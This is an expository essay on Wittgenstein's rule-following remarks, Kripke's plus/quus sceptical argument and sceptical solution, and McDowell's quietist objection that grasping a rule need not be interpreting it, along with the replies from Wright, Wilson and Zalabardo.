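# Quietist readings of Wittgenstein on rules, and whether knowing an intended rule needs a fact behind it

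## Wittgenstein's passages on rules and Kripke's reading of them, 1953 to 1982

The rule-following problem, in the philosophy of language and mind, is about what makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another when both fit everything the person has done so far. Philosophers usually state it with arithmetic, where rules are plainest, but it also applies to words and thoughts. If someone means blue by "blue", the word is correct for some things and incorrect for others, much as some numbers correctly continue a series under the rule "add 2" and others do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) extends the comparison to intentions. In its example, a person who intends to see a play on Wednesday but stays home to grade exams has not acted in accord with the intention. Accord is the relation between a rule, an order or an intention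 and the acts that comply with it.

Following a rule means acting on a rule one has grasped. A child who copies the numerals 2, 4, 6, 8 from the doors along one side of a street produces a series that fits "add 2", but has not grasped any rule and so is not following one. The difficulty is to say what grasping a rule consists in.

The modern discussion goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), whose remarks on rules run roughly from §138 to §242. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew from these remarks an argument that no fact about a person settles which rule that person means or follows. The book prompted a very large literature. Some of Kripke's critics, including John McDowell and the co-authors Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, replied that Wittgenstein never accepted this problem and had instead exposed the confusion that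 produces it. Their position is a form of quietism, the view that philosophy should remove the confusion behind such a question rather than answer it with a theory.

### The pupil who writes 1004

In §185 Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who, by the usual criteria, has mastered the series of natural numbers. His teacher then teaches him to respond to orders of the form "+n" by writing 0, n, 2n, 3n and so on, and gives him exercises and tests up to 1000. When the teacher has him continue "+2" past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

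The teacher protests that the pupil should have added two. The pupil is puzzled, because he thought this was how he had to do it. In the revised translation of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (2009), he points to the series and answers, "But I did go on in the same way". Repeating the old examples would be no use. Wittgenstein suggests we might say that the pupil naturally understands our order, together with our explanations, as we would understand an order to go up in twos as far as 1000, in fours to 2000, in sixes to 3000, and so on. He compares the pupil to a person who naturally reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

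The examples do not by themselves exclude what the pupil does, because they all stop at or before 1000, and up to that point the ordinary rule and the pupil's rule yield the same numerals. The teacher cannot point to any line of the exercise book that fits "+2" as she meant it but not as he took it. More practice would only move the problem further along the series. Had the tests gone up to 10,000, a rule that changes its step at 10,000 would have fitted them all. Since the lessons cover only part of an endless series, there will always be rules that agree on everything taught and differ later.

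At §186 someone objects that the teacher meant the pupil to write the next but one number after *every* number, and that all the single steps follow from this. Wittgenstein answers that the question is what follows from that sentence at any given stage. The pupil has to apply the sentence too, and if he took "+2" in his own way, he may take "the next but one" in a matching way. He already believes that he did the same thing throughout, so an appeal to sameness does not help the teacher. Wittgenstein adds that it would "almost be more correct" to say that each step needs a fresh decision than that it needs a fresh intuition. He says "almost", and does not go on to assert that we decide at each step what the rule requires.

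None of this makes the pupil right. The teacher meant 1002, and we would ordinarily say that the pupil got it wrong. The example challenges a certain idea of what that judgment is based on. Wittgenstein describes this idea at §188 as the thought that, in meaning the order, the teacher's mind flew ahead and took all the steps before anyone wrote them down. At §218 he pictures it differently, with the beginning of a series as the visible part of a pair of rails that run on, unseen, to infinity.

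### The text of §201

Section 198, on the signpost, comes between the passage about the pupil and the most famous of the remarks. A speaker asks how a rule can show him what to do at a given point, when whatever he does accords with the rule on some interpretation. Wittgenstein rejects this way of putting it and replies that an interpretation hangs in the air together with the thing it interprets and cannot hold it up. He then asks what a signpost has to do with his actions, and suggests that he has been trained to react to it in a certain way. He admits at once that this sounds like a mere cause, but adds that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom.

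In the first paragraph of §201, Wittgenstein looks back on this discussion and describes its outcome as a paradox, that "no course of action could be determined by a rule". His reason is that, whatever someone does, there is some way of taking the rule on which the act complies with it. Under a suitable interpretation of "+2", the pupil's 1004 complies with the order. But 1004 conflicts with the order under the usual interpretation, and 1002 conflicts with it under the pupil's. If every act can count both as complying and as failing to comply, the distinction is lost, and "there would be neither accord nor conflict here".

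In the second paragraph, Wittgenstein calls this a misunderstanding. His evidence is that the argument has offered one interpretation after another, each satisfying us for a moment, until we think of another behind it. He concludes that we have "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that it shows in what we call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases. In a short third paragraph, he proposes to restrict the word "interpretation" to replacing one expression of a rule with another. In that sense, "write the next but one number" is an interpretation of "+2", but writing down 1002 is not an interpretation of anything.

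Every party to the later dispute uses words from two of Wittgenstein's remarks, §202 and §217. According to §202, obeying a rule is a practice, an established and regular way of using signs that people are trained in, and thinking that one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. In §217 Wittgenstein asks how he is able to obey a rule. He answers that once he has run out of justifications, he has reached bedrock and his spade turns. He is then inclined to say that this is simply what he does.

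Kripke took the paradox in the first paragraph of §201 to be the central problem of the *Philosophical Investigations*. McDowell later based his objection to Kripke's reading on the second paragraph.

### Plus and quus

An earlier version of Kripke's book appeared in a 1981 collection, according to Verheggen's *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. Kripke said he was presenting "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke", and thought that Wittgenstein himself would not approve of many of his formulations. For that reason, people often speak of "Kripke's Wittgenstein" as if he were a third philosopher. Kripke considered the problem the most radical and original sceptical problem in philosophy so far. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* reasonably contrasts that claim with the close analogies Kripke himself drew with Hume, Berkeley,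 Quine and Goodman.

The argument begins with a sum. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. (You have surely gone higher, but some bound exists for everyone, and the argument works with any.) Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A "bizarre" sceptic, as Kripke calls him, tells you that you ought to have answered 5. He does not dispute that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. He suggests that when you used the word "plus" and the sign "+" in the past, you did not mean addition by them. You meant another function, quaddition or "quus", which Kripke writes ⊕ and defines like this:

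x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Both functions give 22 for 12 and 10, and 112 for 56 and 56. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 but quaddition gives 5, because neither number is below 57. By hypothesis, you have never added numbers of 57 or more, so every sum you have worked out agrees with both functions. If you meant quus by "+" and want to go on using the sign as you always have, you should answer 5.

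Kripke admits that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, he argues, some fact about you must make it false, and he asks what that fact is. The sceptic grants that you remember your past perfectly, calculate without slips, and have before you every fact that might bear on the matter, whether about your mind or your outward behaviour.

These concessions make the sceptic's doubt one about whether any fact makes it true that you meant addition. A sceptic about knowledge typically accepts that there is a truth but doubts that we are well placed to find it. Here you are as well placed as anybody could be, so if you still cannot produce the fact, the conclusion has to be that it does not exist. Most commentators read the argument this way, as one about what there is, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records Hannah Ginsborg as a dissenter who defends an epistemological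 reading. The sceptic talks about the past only for convenience, since he needs words with a settled meaning to put his challenge to you at all. But if nothing made it the case that you meant addition yesterday, nothing makes it the case today, and the same reasoning applies to "green" or "table".

Kripke sets two conditions on an answer. First, it must identify a fact that constitutes your meaning plus and not quus, which implies that the fact picks out the correct response in every case, 125 for 68 + 57 and so on without end. Second, it must show how you are justified in giving that response, since otherwise your confident "125" is no better than a leap in the dark. Hardly anyone disputes the demand about correct responses, but there is much less agreement about what the demand for justification amounts to. Some readers take Kripke to mean that a fact about meaning creates an obligation,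 so that whoever means addition *ought* to answer 125. Others think the fact must be something the speaker can consult and be guided by.

### The candidates

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* counts at least ten candidates for the missing fact. The simplest is your past use of the sign, but this can't be the missing fact because quus is defined so that all your past answers fit both functions.

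One objection to Kripke's sceptic is that you learnt addition as a method, not as a list of answers. To add x and y, you count out x marbles in one heap and y marbles in another, push the heaps together and count them all. The sceptic replies by asking what you meant by "count". Perhaps you meant *quount*, where to quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way unless it was made by joining two heaps, one of which held 57 marbles or more, in which case the answer is 5. If you explain "count" by a further rule, he will reinterpret the words of that rule in the same way. This repeats the series of interpretations in §201. At some point you will have to say that a rule cannot be taken in a deviant way, and then explain what makes that rule special.

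Kripke discussed dispositions at much greater length. A glass is fragile if it would shatter when struck, whether or not anything ever strikes it. In the same way, perhaps, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to answer with the sum when asked. This view is attractive because dispositions, unlike past behaviour, cover sums you could have done but didn't. Yesterday you were surely disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57, which rules out the first version of quus.

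You are disposed to add more numbers than you ever will, but your dispositions are still finite, because some numbers are so long that you would die before you had taken them in. The sceptic can therefore redefine quaddition so that it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for you to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for all other pairs. Your present dispositions then fit both functions. A defender of the dispositional account may appeal to what you would say if you had a bigger brain and a much longer life. Kripke answers that we have no idea what such a creature would say, since it might go insane or settle into some quus-like habit. If the defender instead stipulates that the improved you would carry out your intentions for the sign "+", the account becomes circular, because it assumes the intention that the dispositions were supposed to explain.

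Simon Blackburn replied in 1984 that ordinary dispositions are infinite in just the way that Kripke found troublesome. A glass is disposed to break even on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay before we could get it there, and Blackburn asked why a person should not have a similarly extended disposition. In 2015 Paul Boghossian pointed out a difference between the two cases. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing its physical nature, but to imagine a woman answering questions about inaccessibly large numbers, we have to give her a brain that no human being could have. Boghossian seems to have the better of this exchange, because a defender of Blackburn still has to describe a woman with such a brain without mentioning what she means by "+".

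Some people also make the same mistake regularly. Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 for 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong. But if her dispositions settle what she means, then she means a different function, one like addition but without carrying, and she never gets that function wrong. Counting only her dispositions to answer *correctly* doesn't help, because which answers are correct depends on what she means.

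Kripke thought that nearly all his objections to the dispositional account reduce to his last one, which is that my dispositions determine what I will say but not what I should say. He held that the relation between meaning and future action is "normative, not descriptive". How much this adds to his other objections depends on how strongly it is read. Almost everyone accepts the weak reading, that some uses of a word are correct and others are not. The stronger reading, that meaning itself places obligations on speakers, has many opponents, including Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi. If they are right, the objection requires only that dispositions distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The problems of finitude and error already make this difficult, and a dispositional theory that solved both would have met most of the requirement.

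Wittgenstein and Kripke both question the idea that a machine, such as a calculator, can contain a whole function even if a person cannot. At §193, Wittgenstein says that we talk as if the parts of a machine could move in only one way, and forget that they may bend, break off or melt. When we talk like that, we are using the machine as a symbol of a way of moving, not predicting what the actual metal will do. Kripke's objection also distinguishes the actual machine from the ideal one. An actual calculator has limited capacity and sometimes breaks down, and to call one of its outputs a malfunction we have to know what its designer meant it to compute. An ideal calculator that never jams or runs out of room exists only as a design, and a design is another expression of a rule, open to the same question as the instructions about marbles.

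A mental image does not settle what someone means by a word, because the image does not include directions for its own use. Someone who pictures green when using the word "green" could apply the image to new objects in a grue-like way as easily as in the normal way (a thing is *grue* if it is green before some chosen date and blue after it). Wittgenstein makes a related point at §239, where he asks how someone who picks out a red thing by the colour image that the word brings to mind is to know which colour that image is of. Kripke also considers the idea that meaning addition has a feeling of its own, as distinctive as a headache. He asks how such a feeling, even if it existed, would help someone choose between 125 and 5.

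Kripke also rejects two more theoretical proposals. The first is that addition is a simpler hypothesis about you than quaddition. It is simpler, but simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about some fact, and the sceptic denies that there is such a fact here. The second comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that words express objective senses that exist whether or not anybody thinks of them. If so, one sense picks out addition and presumably another picks out quaddition, and the sceptic will ask what makes it true that you have grasped the first and not the second.

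The remaining reply is that meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state, one that does not consist in images, dispositions or anything else. Kripke concedes that this move "may in a sense be irrefutable", but calls it desperate. He finds it mysterious how such a state could fit into a finite mind, which cannot have considered every possible sum, and yet bear on all of them. He also finds it mysterious that you apparently know about the state directly, with fair certainty, although you do not find it by introspection as you would a pain. Later philosophers have defended primitive meaning against both objections.

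### The sceptical solution and three claims about facts

Having ruled out every candidate fact, the sceptic concludes that "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air". George Wilson later distinguished two conclusions. The basic conclusion is that no fact about speakers, of the sort the sceptic was looking for, makes it the case that they mean one thing rather than another. The radical conclusion is that nobody ever means anything by any word. The radical conclusion follows from the basic one only with a further premise, which Kripke calls classical realism. This is roughly the view that a sentence such as "Jones means addition by '+'" gets its meaning from a condition in the world that would make it true. Kripke thought the radical conclusion "insane and intolerable", and self-defeating, since if it were true the words stating it would mean nothing.

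Kripke's Wittgenstein therefore keeps the basic conclusion and gives up the realism. Kripke compares this with David Hume's treatment of causation and calls it a sceptical solution. A straight solution would refute the sceptic by finding the fact. The sceptical solution asks when people may properly assert "Jones means addition by '+'" and how the practice of asserting it is useful to them, instead of what must be the case for it to be true. They may assert it when Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and when his wrong answers look like slips in a familiar procedure, unlike "5" for 68 + 57. The practice is useful, for example, when a customer hands a grocer a slip reading "five red apples" and relies on the grocer to count as the customer does. On Kripke's account, this agreement between people is a brute fact that no fact about meaning explains. Because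 the conditions for assertion refer to other people, he concludes that they do not apply to one person considered in isolation, which is how he accounts for Wittgenstein's rejection of a private language.

Most commentators, including Wright (1984), have taken this to mean that talk about meaning does not state facts. Boghossian (1989) pressed an objection to the solution on that reading. Any sentence, whatever its function, has correct and incorrect occasions for use, and the sceptic can ask what makes these occasions the correct ones rather than some quus-like variant of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "Let's write a fugue!", which states no fact. The sceptic can still ask what makes it fit a plan to write a fugue rather than a plan to write a fugue until some date and a novel after that. Wilson avoided the difficulty by reading Kripke's Wittgenstein as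 rejecting only the classical realist's conception of facts about meaning, not the facts themselves.

That dispute shows how much depends on what "no fact" means. One can hold any of three views about the statement that the teacher meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. On the first, no fact makes the statement true, though it is useful or proper to say it. On the second, the statement is true and something else has to make it true. This would be a *constitutive fact*, which somebody could state in full without using the notions of meaning or rule, perhaps by describing the teacher's brain or her habits of response. Dispositional theories try to supply one. On the third, the statement is true and needs no such fact behind it. On this view, it is already a fact that she meant 1002, and there is no deeper description to be found that makes it one. Anyone who doubts it can ask her, or look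 at how she was taught and how she teaches.

Kripke's argument bears hardest on those who believe that the teacher meant something definite and accept that this requires a constitutive fact, because he searches for such a fact at length in uses, rules, dispositions, machines and images. Against somewho rejects that requirement, he has the passage on the primitive state, which takes up about three pages of his book, compared with ten on dispositions. There he calls the state mysterious but does not show that it involves a contradiction. The charge of mystery still needs an answer. One could try to explain how a finite mind can be in a state that bears on endlessly many cases, or argue, as the quietists do, that the state looks mysterious only to someone who already pictures understanding in the wrong way.

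## McDowell's objection of 1984, that grasping a rule need not be interpreting it

McDowell's *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984), published two years after Kripke's book, argues that the sceptical paradox depends on an assumption about understanding that Wittgenstein rejected. The paper began as a response to Simon Blackburn, but its main targets are Kripke and Crispin Wright.

McDowell starts from the ordinary idea, which he describes as contractual, that learning what a word means commits us to using it in certain ways later. Someone who has learnt "yellow" has to apply it to some things and withhold it from others to stay faithful to what she learnt. He thinks Wittgenstein leaves this idea alone and attacks only a misconception of it. McDowell's evidence is §195, where a speaker suggests that when he grasps the sense of a word, its future use is already present "in a queer way".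 Wittgenstein answers that of course the use is present in some sense, and that only the phrase "in a queer way" is wrong.

### The second paragraph of §201

Kripke identifies the sceptical paradox with the paradox in the first paragraph of §201, and reads Wittgenstein as accepting it. But in the second paragraph Wittgenstein says that the reasoning contains a misunderstanding. McDowell objects that Kripke's reading has no room for this. If a paradox comes from a misunderstanding, the right response is to correct it, which leaves no paradox to accept. Peter Winch and Colin McGinn made much the same complaint at about the same time.

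In McDowell's reconstruction of the misunderstanding, someone asks what could constitute my understanding "plus" in such a way that only certain answers accord with it. I look for a fact that would constitute my having correctly interpreted what my teacher said and showed me. Perhaps I find a formula I had in mind, which satisfies me until I realize I could have interpreted it differently. I then look for whatever constitutes my having interpreted the formula correctly, and the same thing happens again. Kripke concludes from this regress of interpretations that nothing constitutes my understanding. On McDowell's reading, Wittgenstein objects to the first step, my assumption that I was looking for an interpretation.

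McDowell also doubts that Kripke's sceptical solution could work. Someone who says that no fact could constitute Jones's meaning addition seems to have given up the right to say that Jones means addition. Kripke blames this inference on classical realism, but opponents of realism use it too. Kripke borrows the contrast between truth conditions and justification conditions from Michael Dummett. In his standard argument against realism, Dummett asks what could constitute the kind of understanding that realists attribute to speakers, finds no satisfactory answer, and infers that nobody has such an understanding. Kripke can hardly call the inference a realist prejudice when the anti-realism he draws on relies heavily on it.

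Weir (2007), in *Kripke's Second Paragraph of Philosophical Investigations 201*, defends Kripke against the charge that he overlooked half of §201. Weir finds the sceptical problem in the first paragraph and the sceptical solution in the second. He argues that both sides agree that the misunderstanding is the idea that we follow rules by interpreting them, but disagree about what happens when we give it up. For Kripke's Wittgenstein, we could only ever have had access to genuine rules through interpretation. When interpretation fails, genuine rule-following is lost too, and we are left with the practice of saying "he obeyed the rule" or "he went against it" under certain conditions. Weir also points out that Kripke reads Wittgenstein as rejecting private language as early as §202. Kripke derives that rejection from the sceptical solution, so he must have thought that the solution was in place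 by the end of §201.

This is a good answer to the charge of carelessness, but it fits the wording of Wittgenstein's paragraph less well. Wittgenstein writes that there *is* a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation, whereas on Weir's account of Kripke there is no way of grasping a rule, only conditions under which we may say that somebody has grasped one.

### The dilemma

McDowell's main argument does not depend on who read which paragraph. He thinks that the assumption about interpretation forces a choice between two intolerable views, and that Wittgenstein's aim is to get us to decline the choice. In steps, the argument runs:

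1. To understand a rule, or any other expression, is always to put an interpretation on it.
2. Either every interpretation is open to further interpretation, or at least one is not.
3. If every interpretation is open to further interpretation, nothing settles which acts accord with a rule, and nobody means anything by any word.
4. If some interpretation is not open to further interpretation, it fixes the correct application in every future case all by itself, like a machine whose parts can never bend or slip.
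5. So, given (1), either meaning is an illusion or understanding works like such a machine.
6. Meaning is not an illusion, and understanding does not work like such a machine.
7. So (1) is false, and there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation.

The outcome in (3) is the sceptical paradox. The machine in (4) comes from a temptation that Wittgenstein describes in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated in 1933 and 1934. We are tempted to say that we can interpret any sign but not its meaning, because the meaning is "the last interpretation". For "+2", the last interpretation would be something that could enter the pupil's mind and make it impossible for him to arrive at 1004. No formula or picture could do this, since he could take any of them in a deviant way. So we imagine something that guides him more reliably than any physical mechanism could, and that is made of nothing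 in particular. McDowell calls it a super-rigid machine, and adds that it is ethereal *because* it is super-rigid.

Two other pictures that Wittgenstein attacks go with this one. The first, from §218, applies the idea of the machine to the rule itself, which is imagined as rails. On this picture, we learn arithmetic to bring our habits into line with the rails. In the second, from §210, a teacher can give only examples and explanations, all of which are open to interpretation, so she cannot hand over the last interpretation. The pupil has to guess it, and his guess matches what she had in mind only by luck.

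Kripke takes Wittgenstein's mockery of the machine as support for the paradox. At §192 Wittgenstein says that we have no model of a certain "superlative fact", and Kripke hears in this a denial that there is any fact in which meaning addition consists. McDowell thinks this is a mistake in logic as well as in reading. Write I for the assumption that understanding is always interpretation, P for the paradox and M for the machine. Steps 2 to 4 show that

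I → (P or M).

Kripke assumes that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. On that assumption, either the paradox holds or some mechanism fixes what the rule requires, so an argument against the mechanism is an argument for the paradox. But if we have an argument against the mechanism and also find the paradox intolerable, we can conclude that the assumption is false. Without it, we have no support for the claim that one of the two must be true, so showing that there is no mechanism gives us no reason to believe the paradox. Everything Wittgenstein says against the rails and the ethereal mechanism can be true while people still mean definite things by their words.

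The argument is valid, and Kripke agrees that the conclusion in (3) is intolerable, but what the argument achieves depends on what "interpretation" means. *The Paradox in PU § 201* argues that some of Kripke's critics neglect the short third paragraph of that section, where Wittgenstein restricts the word to replacing one expression of a rule with another. Few people need convincing that understanding is not always interpretation in that narrow sense. McDowell cites Wittgenstein's example of an absent-minded man who turns left at the order "Right turn!", clutches his forehead, says "Oh! right turn", and turns right. The man does not seem to be replacing one form of words with another.

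But Kripke's candidates included mental images and feelings, which are not forms of words, so the rejected assumption has to be wider to cover them. In 1992 McDowell supplied a wider version, "the master thesis", which Zalabardo sets out in *Wittgenstein on Accord* (2003). According to this thesis, nothing in a person's mind can sort acts into those that accord with it and those that don't unless she interprets it in one of several possible ways. If this is false, Kripke cannot dismiss every state of mind by saying that I am free to interpret it differently later.

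McDowell's objection leaves Kripke's case against dispositions intact, because that case does not rely on the regress of interpretations. McDowell praises the case, and takes its main point to be that a disposition is not the kind of thing that the acts manifesting it can be faithful to. For example, a glass that shatters is not being faithful to its fragility. Rejecting the assumption that grasping a rule must be interpreting it therefore does not supply the constitutive fact that the sceptic demanded, but it does remove one reason for thinking that nobody would mean anything without such a fact.

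### The signpost, and acting without a justification

If we can grasp a rule without interpreting it, we need an explanation of how this is possible. McDowell finds one in §202, where Wittgenstein says that obeying a rule is a practice, and finds the same explanation in the remark about the signpost.

A walker who comes to a fork and turns left, where the signpost points, does not normally consult a principle about which end of the board matters. She reacts as she was trained to. In §198 a speaker objects that this explains only how she came to turn left, not what makes this a case of *going by* the signpost. McDowell thinks the objection would be right if training only caused movements. If we said only that someone had conditioned her to veer left at the sight of a pointed board, we would be describing a movement and its cause, with nothing in it that she could get right or wrong. Wittgenstein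 replies by appealing to the custom of using signposts. McDowell takes this to mean that the walker's training introduced her to the custom, and that we can describe her as following the signpost because what she does belongs to that custom.

The training also explains why justifications come to an end. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein imagines being asked the colour of a flower. He says that he is absolutely sure it is red and that, slips of the tongue aside, he could not have called the wrong colour "red". His certainty in using the word is part of what we call describing, just as a measuring rod has to be rigid before anyone can measure with it. In another remark he asks how a drowning man who shouts "Help!" knows what the word means, and answers that this is how the man reacts in that situation.

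Saying that we call a flower red because it is red only repeats the word and doesn't justify using it. Wittgenstein says at §289 that we use words "without a justification" at bedrock, and he immediately adds that this is not the same as using them "without right". McDowell puts great weight on this addition. Even where reasons have run out, a use of a word can be correct or incorrect. A person who calls the flower red may have nothing further to say in support of it, yet she is entitled to the word, and she would be mistaken if she called the flower green.

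McDowell wants to avoid two errors, which he compares to Scylla and Charybdis. Scylla is the view that understanding is always interpretation, with the dilemma that follows from it. People who avoid Scylla by stressing how immediate and "blind" our reactions are may end up with Charybdis, the view that beneath our justifications there are only noises, movements and feelings of compulsion, and no norms. That view would also make meaning an illusion. A custom is supposed to let us avoid both errors, since a reaction that involves no interpretation can still count as correct or incorrect by belonging to the custom.

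McDowell admits that this is only a programme so far, and that someone still has to explain how custom does what he needs it to do. He proposes that learning a language gives people the ability to hear what others mean in their words, which is why he thinks the practice has to be communal. When a farmer shouts "Shut the gate!", a visitor who knows no English hears sounds and might form a hypothesis about their purpose. An English speaker hears a request to shut the gate, without first having to work out a meaning hidden behind the sounds. McDowell gives the same account of how we understand orders.

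The proposal explains how knowledge of meaning could be direct, but it does not explain to someone who lacks the notion of meaning what the English speaker has that the visitor lacks. McDowell thinks this is as it should be. He quotes Wittgenstein's remark that the difficult thing is not to dig down to the ground but to recognise the ground before us as the ground, and takes it as a warning not to look for a level of description that leaves out meaning and correctness.

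### The argument against Wright's early reading

Wright's *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980) is McDowell's main example of someone who fell into Charybdis. Wright began with a speaker who thinks that she, at least, knows what pattern of use her understanding of a word commits her to. As long as she pays attention, any application she sincerely makes will seem to her to fit her understanding, so she cannot make sense of a difference between seeming to fit and really fitting. If she aims to speak as others do, she can go wrong, because she may find herself out of step with them. But the community has nothing beyond its own agreement to check that agreement against. Wright concluded that the community as a whole does not go right or wrong; "rather, it just goes."

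On this reading, Wittgenstein denied that the correct use of a word in new cases is independent of our ratification, the verdict we eventually give. As Wright recognised, this has a serious drawback. We ordinarily think that a stone at the bottom of the sea is yellow or is not, whether or not anyone ever looks. This assumes that our word "yellow" already applies to the stone or fails to apply to it. If whether the word applies depends on our verdict, then so does the stone's colour.

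McDowell argues that Wright's account leaves, at the basic level, only human beings who make sounds in the presence of objects and feel some constraint or confidence as they do so. Their sounds and feelings match because they belong to one species and have had similar training. Nothing at this level is correct or incorrect. Wright hopes to bring correctness in when one member of the group responds differently and the others object. But their objecting, described in the same terms, is only more sounds and feelings. If one person's noise in front of a lemon does not amount to calling it yellow, it is hard to see why a hundred matching noises would. Being open to correction might explain why these people have the *impression* that they are subject to norms, but it would not make them subject to any.

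Blackburn had already complained, against Wittgenstein, that a crowd of wooden people with propensities to make noises is just more of whatever one of them is. McDowell agrees with the complaint but thinks it applies to Wittgenstein only as certain commentators read him. He points out that Wittgenstein himself kept insisting on the difference between "This is yellow" and "Most English speakers would call this yellow". Wright can say that the difference is obvious, since only the first sentence calls the thing yellow. McDowell asks how Wright, given the materials he started with, could be entitled to describe anybody as *calling* a thing yellow.

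This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks that numbers alone can turn regularities into rules. But it isn't true in general that a group must lack whatever each of its members lacks. Handing over a slip of printed paper isn't payment if only one person treats it as money, but it is if enough people do. A defender of Wright could say that correctness arises in a similar way. McDowell would presumably answer that the people in this example already have states with content, namely beliefs about what the paper is worth and expectations about what others will accept. Wright's basic level includes no such states. The money example therefore doesn't answer the objection, though it does show that the objection depends on how little Wright attributes to the individuals.

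McDowell traces the bareness to an anti-realist demand that Wright shared with Dummett. They held that understanding must show fully in behaviour, and that we must be able to describe this behaviour without drawing on knowledge of the language. We may therefore say that a speaker "assented to such-and-such a sentence when facing the lemon", but not that she "said that the lemon was yellow". From behaviour described this way, we can at most predict more behaviour. Wright inferred that understanding is not a grasp of patterns that extend to new cases. McDowell agrees that this follows from the demand, but he rejects the conclusion and therefore the demand.

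McDowell uses the same idea to answer a worry about other people. My friend might start using "yellow" in some wild way next year, so it may seem that I can't claim to know what she means by it now. He replies that in claiming to understand her, I claim at most to know what she will do *if* she sticks to the pattern she is now following, which is not a prediction of what she will actually do. If she lost her mind next year, I would no longer understand her, but that would not mean I had never understood her.

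So McDowell wants a middle position. The patterns we grasp hold independently of our verdicts, and even a unanimous community is wrong if it calls a thing yellow that isn't. But they do not reach out to new cases by themselves, without the techniques and judgments of the people who use them. (Wright came back to the question of what is left at bedrock in *Rule-Following without Reasons* (2007).)

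### Whether Kripke's Wittgenstein also rejects the paradox

Wilson distinguishes a basic sceptical conclusion, that no fact of the kind the sceptic wanted settles what a speaker means, from a radical one, that nobody means anything. This distinction offers a stronger defence of Kripke than Weir's. Hossein Khani uses it in *A Critical Review of the Mainstream Reading of Kripke's Wittgenstein* to answer McDowell, Colin McGinn, and Baker and Hacker. He identifies the paradox of §201 with the radical conclusion. On his reading, Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the basic conclusion but rejects the paradox, because he rejects the classical realism needed to derive the radical conclusion from the basic one. If this is right, Kripke's Wittgenstein also holds that the paradox comes from a misunderstanding, and Kripke's interpretation is consistent with all of §201.

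McDowell seems to have been unfair to Kripke here. He says Kripke could attribute acceptance of the paradox to Wittgenstein only because Kripke missed how devastating it is. But Kripke himself said that a complete denial of meaning would be self-defeating, and he designed the sceptical solution to avoid such a denial.

It is less clear that Hossein Khani's Wittgenstein has found the misunderstanding that §201 is about. Wittgenstein says we show this misunderstanding by giving one interpretation after another. That concerns what we take grasping a rule to be, and it has no obvious connection with the theory that sentences get their meaning from conditions that would make them true. The basic conclusion, which this defence keeps, also owes much of its support to the regress, since Kripke rejects instructions and images because the speaker could interpret them differently. If Wittgenstein thought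 that this reasoning starts from a mistake, it would have given him no reason to accept even the basic conclusion.

Wilson's *On the Skepticism about Rule-Following in Kripke's Version of Wittgenstein* (2011) later stated more exactly what is in doubt. Kripke compared Wittgenstein with Hume, who questioned whether past causes necessitate their future effects. On Wilson's account, Kripke's Wittgenstein questions whether what a speaker now means by a term determines in advance whether it applies to each of an indefinite range of unexamined things. Wilson calls this prior semantic determination, and one can doubt it without doubting that people mean things.

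This narrows the disagreement but does not end it, since prior determination is close to what McDowell thinks Wittgenstein wanted to keep. Both sides now agree that the teacher who said "+2" meant something. McDowell holds that her meaning it already settled that 1002 comes after 1000, and that there is nothing queer about this. Wilson's Kripke denies that her meaning settled this in advance, and relies on the conditions under which we may properly say that she meant 1002. §195 gives McDowell some support, because Wittgenstein says there that the future use is "of course" present, though he adds "in some sense" and does not immediately say which sense.

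### The charge of hidden platonism

Several critics have thought that McDowell's middle position is a form of the platonism he claims to reject. Platonism here is the view that the mind can grasp universals, such as the property of being square or the addition function, which by their own nature determine which things fit them. The addition function, unlike a sentence about addition, does not need anyone to take it in the right way.

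Zalabardo first uses this against Kripke. When Kripke rejects Frege's objective senses as an answer, he supposes that a person could grasp one only through some idea in her mind. He never considers that the universal itself might be present to her mind. Zalabardo argues that Kripke has therefore assumed from the start that everything in the mind needs interpreting, and so has not refuted the platonist. This assumption is the master thesis, which McDowell rejects. Platonists would welcome that rejection, since they have always held that we can have in mind something that sorts acts without an interpretation.

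McDowell does offer a way to tell the positions apart. He portrays the platonist as starting with an inert sign, seeing that it could mean anything, and bringing in the last interpretation to stop the regress. Zalabardo replies that no platonist need reason like that, because no regress starts if one begins with a universal. He concludes that McDowell's Wittgenstein has neither refuted platonism nor described an alternative to it.

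McDowell and the platonist seem most likely to differ over custom. A platonist's universal would sort square things from the rest even if there had never been any people. McDowell denies that meanings "take care of themselves", and says that whatever is involved in taking part in our customs is equally involved in being able to judge at all. But a platonist can agree that children need training, and say that it puts them in touch with a standard that existed anyway. McDowell needs training to do more than that, without letting the standard depend on our verdicts, since that would take him back to Wright's view. He states that there must be a position between the two, because meaning would otherwise be an illusion. This gives a reason to think the position exists, but doesn't describe it. Zalabardo's criticism leaves McDowell's argument against Wright intact, and also the dilemma, because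 Zalabardo's platonist also denies that understanding is always interpretation. But it undermines McDowell's assurance that rejecting the assumption that understanding is always interpretation is enough to free us from the platonist's picture of rules as rails.

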